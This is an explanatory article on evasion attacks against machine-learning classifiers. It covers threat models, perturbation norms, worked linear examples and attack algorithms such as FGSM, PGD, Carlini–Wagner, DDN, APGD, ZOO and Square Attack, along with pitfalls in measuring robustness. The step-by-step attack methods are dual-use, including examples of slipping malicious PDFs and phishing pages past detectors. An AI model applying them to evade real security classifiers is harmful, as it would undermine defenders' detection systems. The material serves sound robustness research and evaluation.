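# Evasion attacks on classifiers and the defences in adversarial-robustness libraries

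## What an evasion attack is and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Most classifiers compute a score for each label, which is higher when the input looks more like that category, and output the label with the highest score. Researchers call these raw scores logits. When rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, they serve as confidence scores. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and the classifier outputs one label if the score is below zero and the other label otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one label to another.

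An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier that is already in use, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. Definitions vary on whether the perturbation has to be small. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy numbered AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave as an adversarial example, and treat small perturbations as common but not essential. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires the perturbation to be small. The wider definition is more useful outside image recognition because a spammer, for example, can make visible changes to the words as long as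 the reader still gets the message.

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data, so that the model is already faulty when it goes into use. In a model extraction attack, the attacker tries to learn the model's architecture or its parameters (the numbers set by training), and can succeed without causing any wrong labels.

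*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the field's start to 2004 and calls the common date of 2014 its primary misconception. In 2004, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) studied adversaries who alter data such as spam so that a classifier lets it through. A year later, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) considered attackers who do not know the filter perfectly in advance. A few well-chosen word changes could fool linear filters and leave the emails readable. In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues) extended the idea to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks, by following the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Its main test case was the detection of malicious PDF files, where adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost any malicious file past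 a linear detector. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues), posted that December and published in 2014, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found them in deep networks for image recognition. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

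### The threat model

Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A threat model specifies all three. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists the lack of a precise threat model among the flaws that can completely invalidate a robustness claim.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. The untargeted goal is never harder, because every targeted success also satisfies it, and with only two labels the goals are the same. This is current usage and matches the NIST taxonomy, but older papers may use these terms differently. Biggio and Roli, for example, use "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs or users, and call targeted and untargeted errors "specific"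 and "generic".

**Limit on the change.** Without a limit the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a picture of a bus. The usual limit is a number ε that the size of the perturbation may not exceed, and four measures of size, or norms, are in common use:

- ℓ∞: the largest change to any single input value
- ℓ2: the Euclidean length, i.e. the square root of the sum of squared changes
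- ℓ1: the sum of the absolute changes
- ℓ0: the number of values changed, by however much

A common setting for images is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The altered values must also stay within the valid range, normally 0 to 1.

These norms approximate a requirement that is hard to formalise, which is that the changed input must still do its job. Sometimes they approximate it well, as in the PDF experiment, where the inputs were keyword counts. Adding an object to a PDF file is easy but deleting one can corrupt it, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only increases in the counts and limited the total increase, which is an ℓ1 limit. Lowd and Meek had used the same measure with a separate weight for each feature. Real attackers may ignore norms altogether. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector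 of phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods in the research literature. A good result under an ℓ∞ limit is little evidence of robustness to such changes.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A score-based attacker can send inputs (queries) to the model and gets confidence scores back, while a decision-based attacker gets only the predicted label. NIST calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it and try them on the real target. In the PDF experiment, this worked almost as well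 as full access, with a substitute trained on only 100 files.

NIST's definition of white-box access includes knowledge of any defence in place. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do tests the worst case. At the other extreme, Biggio and Roli doubt that a "zero-knowledge" attacker exists, because anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if it tells animals apart, that it was trained on pictures of animals.

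### A worked example

Linear classifiers are as vulnerable as deep networks, a point that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made against the common reading of adversarial examples as a flaw of deep learning. They are also simple enough to attack by hand. Take a classifier with three inputs, each between 0 and 1, weights w = (2, −1, 2) and bias −1. Its score is

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1

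and the label is positive unless the score is below zero. At x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) the score is 1.8 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 1 = 1.4. A perturbation δ changes the score by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃, wherever x happens to be, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere: it is w. The attacker has to bring the score down by 1.4 with the smallest possible δ, and what counts as smallest depends on the norm.

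In ℓ2, the most efficient direction is opposite to w. A step of length r that way lowers the score by r times the length of w, which is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the boundary is 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 away. In ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then drops by ε(2 + 1 + 2) = 5ε, so the distance is 1.4/5 = 0.28. In ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole change into one input with the largest weight, so the distance is 1.4/2 = 0.7. The same move is optimal in ℓ0 because it changes only one input.

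| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.47 | (−0.31, +0.16, −0.31) | (0.59, 0.56, 0.19) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.28 | (−0.28, +0.28, −0.28) | (0.62, 0.68, 0.22) |
| ℓ1 | 0.70 | (−0.70, 0, 0) | (0.20, 0.40, 0.50) |
| ℓ0 | 1 input | (−0.70, 0, 0) | (0.20, 0.40, 0.50) |

Each altered input has a score of 0, up to rounding, which puts it on the boundary, and a slightly larger change flips the label. For example, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 reaches (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), where the score is −0.1.

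The smallest perturbation in one norm can break a limit set in another. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation moves two inputs by 0.31 and so exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, while the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation stays within it. The valid range also rules out some changes. The third input has the same weight as the first, but it can't cross the boundary on its own because it would have to fall from 0.5 to −0.2, which is outside the range. The attack on the linear PDF detector followed the ℓ1 logic by raising the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight to its cap, then moving on to the next keyword.

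With three inputs, 0.28 is a large change. But the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum tends to grow with the number of inputs. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If the weights had the same average size as here and the score were still 1.4, the boundary would be about 0.001 away. This overstates the effect because weights usually shrink as the number of inputs grows, but it shows how changes too small to see can add up to a wrong label.

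### Success rates and robust accuracy

No such formula exists for a deep network. The gradient differs from one input to the next and the boundary is curved, so an attacker has to search. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker limits the perturbation's size to ε and searches within that limit for the most damaging perturbation. In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. On the linear example, a fixed-budget ℓ∞ attack fails at ε = 0.25 and succeeds at ε = 0.3, while a minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation of size 0.28.

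The earliest work included both kinds. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen label, but approximated it because the exact minimum is hard to compute. Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and lowered the score as far as they could within it, because a defender can shift the threshold slightly to undo an attack that only just crosses the boundary.

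The standard measures are the attack success rate and robust accuracy. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, defines the attack success rate at ε as the share of test inputs for which the attack produces an error with a perturbation no larger than ε. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this rate, or the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the attack. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, because an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a success with a perturbation of size zero.

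Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images before any attack, and an attacker finds perturbations within the limit that make it mislabel another 400. Clean accuracy is 95%, robust accuracy is 55%, and the attack success rate is 450/1,000, or 45%. An evaluator who leaves out the 50 images would report a success rate of 400/950, or 42%, so comparing success rates between papers requires checking the denominator.

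Results of minimum-norm attacks are usually summarised by the mean or median size of the perturbations found. The median is the perturbation limit at which half the attacks succeed. None of these single numbers gives the accuracy at other limits, so Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one with better clean accuracy loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would favour the less robust classifier.

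### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within the limit. An attack can prove that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered input to check. A failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have been poor. If an attack misses an input's adversarial examples, the evaluator wrongly counts that input as robust, so the measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but not lower.

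This can easily happen in the linear example. Suppose an evaluator with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 moves each input up or down by 0.3 at random. Only one of the eight possible combinations brings the score below zero. An evaluator who tried four combinations and missed that one would record the point as robust, although the boundary is 0.28 away. With 784 inputs, random trials have practically no chance of finding the best combination.

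In the 2013 PDF experiment, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to their search, which stalled after a few steps on most malicious files because it reached flat regions where the gradient of the score is close to zero. When they added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, many more attacks evaded the same networks, so the first measurement had overestimated their robustness.

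For this reason *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence, and describes even their result as an upper bound on robustness. Biggio and Roli write that full-knowledge attacks give empirical upper bounds on the damage, which would mean a lower bound on robustness. This holds only for attackers who know less, and only if the search comes close to the best possible perturbation. How close it comes is normally unknown. Cinà and colleagues estimate the best perturbation for each input by running 102 attack implementations and keeping the smallest one that succeeds, but a better attack could find a smaller one. A guaranteed lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the input, which certified defences supply.

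Few evaluators write their attacks from scratch. Most can use a robustness library, a software package that provides attacks, and often defences, through one interface, so that the same few lines of code can run any of the attacks against a model. The measured robust accuracy then also depends on the quality of the library's code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that developers of public libraries frequently rewrite attacks without checking them against the originals, which can introduce bugs or weaken the attack without anyone noticing.

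## Attacks with full access to the model

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of any output with respect to the input with one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of input values. Developers use the same computation in training to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

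The usual loss is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the logits z into confidence scores p, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the true label k:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)  and  L = −log pₖ

The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as pₖ approaches zero. For a classifier with two labels and a single score g, the loss on a positive input is log(1 + e^(−g)).

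### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a fixed-budget attack that needs a single gradient. It starts from a linear approximation of the loss around the input:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

The last term is linear in δ. As with the linear classifier in the previous section, the best choice under an ℓ∞ limit is therefore to move every input value by the full ε, here in the direction that raises the loss:

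x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

That classifier has weights (2, −1, 2) and gives the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 1.4. The gradient of the loss is the weight vector multiplied by −1/(1 + e^1.4) ≈ −0.198, or about (−0.40, +0.20, −0.40). With ε = 0.3, FGSM gives the same altered input as before, (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), with a score of −0.1. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.74, although the linear approximation predicts only 0.52. The approximation still gives the right direction, so on a linear model FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit.

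There is no such guarantee for deep networks, but FGSM still worked on them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack with ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout neural network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits after a change this large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

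The paper took the success of a method that takes so little computation as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on piecewise linear networks, which divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the explanation, but the method can still work because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the logit of the attacker's chosen label changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

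A single step often fails when the attacker wants a particular label. The targeted version of FGSM subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the target label's loss from the image. Carlini and Wagner ran it with random targets and looked for any ε that worked. It succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of images from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Taking many small steps instead of one large one raised these rates to 100%, 100% and 99%.

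### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this repeated step into a systematic search within the limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set: reset any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
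4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point if the attack has failed, and count the input as robust only if every run fails.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ)))

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

In the linear example with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, PGD might start at the random point (1.0, 0.2, 0.6). After four steps, it reaches (0.6, 0.6, 0.2), where the score is zero. The fifth step would take the first input to 0.5 and the third to 0.1. Both are outside the limit, so the projection returns them to 0.6 and 0.2, while the second input moves to 0.7. PGD therefore ends where FGSM did. On a curved loss, the two attacks can end at different points because PGD recomputes the gradient after every small move.

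Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that few attacks that use only gradients can beat PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient attack would find much higher losses, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The networks they trained on PGD examples were more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

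The conjecture is about losses, but robust accuracy depends on labels. If an input is close to being misclassified at the limit, a slightly higher loss can make the attack succeed. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), restarts had a larger effect than extra steps. Increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images.

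*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested vision transformers and CLIP models, which link images to text, and found that even three random starts per input raised the attack success rate on every dataset. The comparison between architectures did not change, so a weak attack may be good enough to rank similar models even when it overestimates their robustness. Such rankings are less reliable when one of the models has a defence that interferes with gradients.

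### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD requires the attacker to set a limit on the perturbation's size in advance. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. This is harder because an attacker can enforce a size limit by projection, but there is no simple way to project an image onto the set of images that the network classifies as t.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement with a penalty. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker minimises

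‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)  with  f = max(m − zₜ, −κ)

where zₜ is the logit of the target label and m is the largest logit among the other labels. With κ = 0, the usual setting, f is positive until the target label has the highest logit and zero afterwards. From then on, only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. A larger κ makes the attacker keep going until the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence.

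**Keeping pixels valid.** The attacker does not optimise the pixels directly but a new variable v for each of them, and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever v is, and the attacker can use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner also tried a simpler method, clipping the pixels after each step. They worried that this would disturb optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps, but clipping did no worse in their MNIST comparison. With random targets, the average perturbation was 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with the change of variables.

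**Finding the penalty weight.** If c is too small, the perturbation that minimises the objective does not change the label. In the linear example, f equals the score while the score is positive. With c = 0.2 the minimum is at δ = (−0.2, +0.1, −0.2), where the score is still 0.5, so the attack fails. From c ≈ 0.31 upwards the minimum lies on the boundary, at the ℓ2 distance of 0.47 calculated earlier. An exact minimiser would therefore find the same perturbation even if c were far too large. Gradient descent on a network is more sensitive to c, because a large value makes the early steps move towards the wrong label without keeping the distance small. On an MNIST network the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations became larger.

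The attacker therefore searches for the smallest c that works, and solves the minimisation again for each candidate. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a robustness library, gives the search as pseudocode. The search starts from a preset c, keeps the closest successful image so far, updates c after each attempt, and stops when the attempts run out or c reaches an upper limit. The pseudocode also uses a constant to guard against numerical overflow, since a pure black or white pixel would need an infinite v.

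The choice of f mattered more than the treatment of pixel limits. Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas for f on MNIST. With random targets and the change of variables, the difference above succeeded in 100% of cases when computed on logits, but in only 44% when computed on softmax outputs. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its average perturbation was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the difference on logits.

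Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached a 100% success rate on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared them mainly with DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the decision boundary. On ImageNet, their ℓ2 attack caused untargeted errors with an average perturbation of 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. Their ℓ∞ attack could give ImageNet photographs any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. However, it was only slightly better than repeated gradient-sign steps, which found smaller perturbations on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets (0.0078 against 0.0092). The attacks also broke defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped earlier attacks.

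### Smaller perturbations without a penalty weight

The search for c takes a lot of computation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best c for different MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, so no single value works for all of them. The paper's attack, DDN, has no penalty. It uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets the size.

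At each iteration, the attacker

1. scales the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to a fixed length α and adds it to the running perturbation δ;
2. multiplies the permitted size ε by 0.95 if the current image is already adversarial, and by 1.05 if it is not;
3. stretches or shrinks δ to length ε, adds it to the original image and clips the pixels to the valid range.

ε starts at 1, and α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error at any point.

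On the linear example, the direction is correct from the start, so only the size changes. It goes to 1.05, then falls by 5% at a time to 0.462, just short of the boundary at 0.467. The next increase takes it back across, to 0.485. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the size by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each new crossing lands slightly closer to the boundary. After about 50 iterations, the best perturbation is within 0.2% of the minimum. On a network, the direction also improves during these iterations.

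Rony and colleagues compared 100 iterations of DDN with a full Carlini–Wagner search on 1,000 images from each dataset, in untargeted attacks:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner: mean ℓ2 size | Carlini–Wagner: time | DDN: mean ℓ2 size | DDN: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 857 s | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 1,793 s | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 127,756 s | 0.383 | 594 s |

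On MNIST, this took 100 gradient computations instead of about 54,000, but the perturbations were 4% larger. DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images and needed 300 iterations to succeed on all of them. DeepFool had a smaller median perturbation than DDN on ImageNet, but it failed on 1.5% of the images there and about a quarter of those in MNIST.

The ℓ0 norm counts changed values, so it has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where σ is 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attacker minimises this sum, divided by the number of input values, together with a logit-difference loss that drops to zero once the predicted label is wrong. The attack rescales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which again separates the direction of the step from its size.

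This smooth version of the count tends to leave many tiny changes, so after every step σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is adversarial and falls while it is not, much like the size in DDN. Cinà and colleagues report that on 18 models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ-zero with the same settings throughout succeeded more often, changed fewer values and ran faster than 11 earlier sparse attacks.

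### When the gradient rounds to zero

Rescaling a gradient helps when it is small, but not when the computer has rounded it to zero. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = (pₖ − 1)∇zₖ + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i

If the classifier is almost certain of the true label, pₖ is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients nearly vanish. A developer can bring this about without making the classifier any more robust. Multiplying the weights and bias of the linear example by 100 leaves every label and the whole decision boundary where they were, but it does this to the gradient:

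| Weights and bias multiplied by | Score at the input | Derivative of the loss for the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 14 | −0.000017 |
| 100 | 140 | −3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

FGSM still works in the second row because it uses only the derivative's sign. The derivative in the third row is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so it becomes exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and an evaluator records the input as robust at ε = 0.3 even though (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) is still an adversarial example.

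Errors begin well before that point. If the logits of two labels differ by 20, the wrong label has a confidence of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit floating point can store this number, but it rounds the true label's confidence to exactly 1. The first coefficient in the formula then becomes zero while the second stays nonzero, so the attacker follows a gradient that raises the wrong label's logit but takes no account of the true label's.

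Carlini and Wagner found that most gradients rounded to zero in networks trained with defensive distillation, where the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Evaluators still encounter zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, traced them in a 20-step PGD attack to 32-bit arithmetic at the network's final softmax layer.

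One remedy is to avoid the exponentials. An untargeted attacker can maximise m − zₖ, the largest wrong logit minus the true one, whose gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. It does depend on the scale of the logits, however, so in principle an extreme rescaling could still cause trouble. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

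DLR = −(zₖ − m) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 8, 5 and 2, with the first label correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The loss requires at least three labels, so it does not apply to the linear example.

Another remedy is to keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before computing it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived the scale that minimises an upper bound on the relative rounding error. The coefficients vanish as above if the logits are too large, and the scaling factor itself shrinks the gradient if they are too small. For two labels, the best gap between the logits under their formula is about 1.28, whatever the original gap. With more labels, the best scale depends on all the logits,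 so the attacker recomputes it at every step.

They compared losses in a 100-step PGD attack on 15 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On one model, from a defence called neural level sets, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.07% with the logit difference and 40.12% with the rescaled loss, so almost half of the robustness measured with cross-entropy was an artefact of the loss. On the other 14 models, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points lower with the rescaled loss than with cross-entropy.

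Yu and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to rounding errors as well. This is less clear, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong label gets in the gradient, which could help an attacker even in exact arithmetic. Running the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects. The exact scale seems to matter little, because an earlier version of the loss that fixed the gap at 1 came within 0.2 points on all 15 models. The rescaled loss still misses some adversarial examples. On one model it left accuracy at 47.05%, while a much longer run with an ensemble of attacks lowered it to 39.76%.

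### Auto-PGD

PGD's success also depends on its step size. A large step repeatedly overshoots the best points, while a small one limits how far the search can move. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations at most fixed step sizes, so a long run is not necessarily a strong attack. With their Auto-PGD (APGD), the user chooses only the number of iterations.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted range in ℓ∞, so a single step can cross from one side to the other. Each move is a weighted combination, three quarters the new PGD step and one quarter the previous move. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

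- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and refines the result later. In a longer run, the checkpoints are proportionally further apart.

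Both conditions depend only on whether one loss is higher than another, not on the size of the difference. In an ℓ∞ attack, the step also uses only the signs of the gradient's components. An evaluator can therefore replace cross-entropy with the DLR loss, whose values have a very different range, without retuning anything. AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around APGD, includes a version of APGD with each loss.

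They tested APGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, against six versions of PGD with different step sizes, with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit difference and 35 with DLR. These are the average robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
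| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, and adapting the step size lowered it by another 1 to 2. On individual models, though, the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR, and never more than 5% better. With ℓ2 limits, the choice of loss made little difference. APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models whose defences disturb the gradient, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

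## Attacks with confidence scores or a substitute model

Without access to a model's parameters, an attacker can't compute its gradients by backpropagation. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradients or to search without gradients for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. The attacker can also craft an adversarial example against a substitute model and try it on the target.

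### Estimating gradients from scores

A derivative is the rate at which the output changes with one input value, so an attacker can measure it by changing that value slightly in both directions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each derivative as

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. The name is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. Here f is the Carlini–Wagner loss, with the logarithms of the confidence scores in place of the logits. In exact arithmetic this loses nothing. Softmax divides every score by the same sum, which cancels in a difference, so log pᵢ − log pₖ = zᵢ − zₖ.

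In the linear example, the score is the difference between the two log confidences, and it is 1.4 at the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.5). Raising the first value by 0.0001 gives 1.4002 and lowering it by the same amount gives 1.3998, so the estimated slope is 0.0004/0.0002 = 2, which is the first weight. Two queries per value, six in total, recover all three weights. But the confidence only moves between 0.80215 and 0.80222. If the service rounded it to three decimals, both queries would return 0.802 and the estimate would be zero. The attacker could then use a larger step h, but the estimate would be less accurate where the loss is curved.

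Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries, two for each input value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a PGD attack with 100 steps would take more than 600,000. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries.

In each round, ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those values, rather than computing a full gradient. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds, or 256,000 queries, for each candidate penalty weight c. On ImageNet they also searched for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the image.

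The attack succeeded without access to the gradient, but it needed many queries. On CIFAR-10 it caused untargeted errors in every case and produced the chosen label in 96.8% of cases. The untargeted perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On Inception-v3, untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of images within 384,000 queries, but the perturbations were about three times as large as the white-box ones. In a harder test, the attack made the network label a bagel as a grand piano after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

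### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradient estimates altogether. Their attack proposes random changes and keeps the ones that help. The loss is the true label's score minus the highest wrong score, so lower is better for the attacker and a negative value means success. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
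2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the whole square's perturbation to that value.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and query the model.
4. Keep the new square if the loss has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with gradually smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

Except where clipping changes it, every value is always at the edge of its permitted range. The best perturbation of a linear model lies there, and successful ℓ∞ perturbations of deep networks usually do too. With 784 inputs, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the best combination of signs at random. But each input to a linear model contributes separately to the score, so an attacker could flip one sign at a time, keep every improvement and reach the best combination in at most 785 queries. The same principle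 applies to deep networks, but without a guarantee of finding the best combination.

The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. Large squares make quick progress at first, and small ones can still find improvements later, when a large change would undo earlier gains.

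The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete patches. In a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when the same number of pixels were scattered at random and given independent signs. The paper also proves that a variant of the random search, which chooses each pixel's sign independently, converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but only for smooth losses without a perturbation limit.

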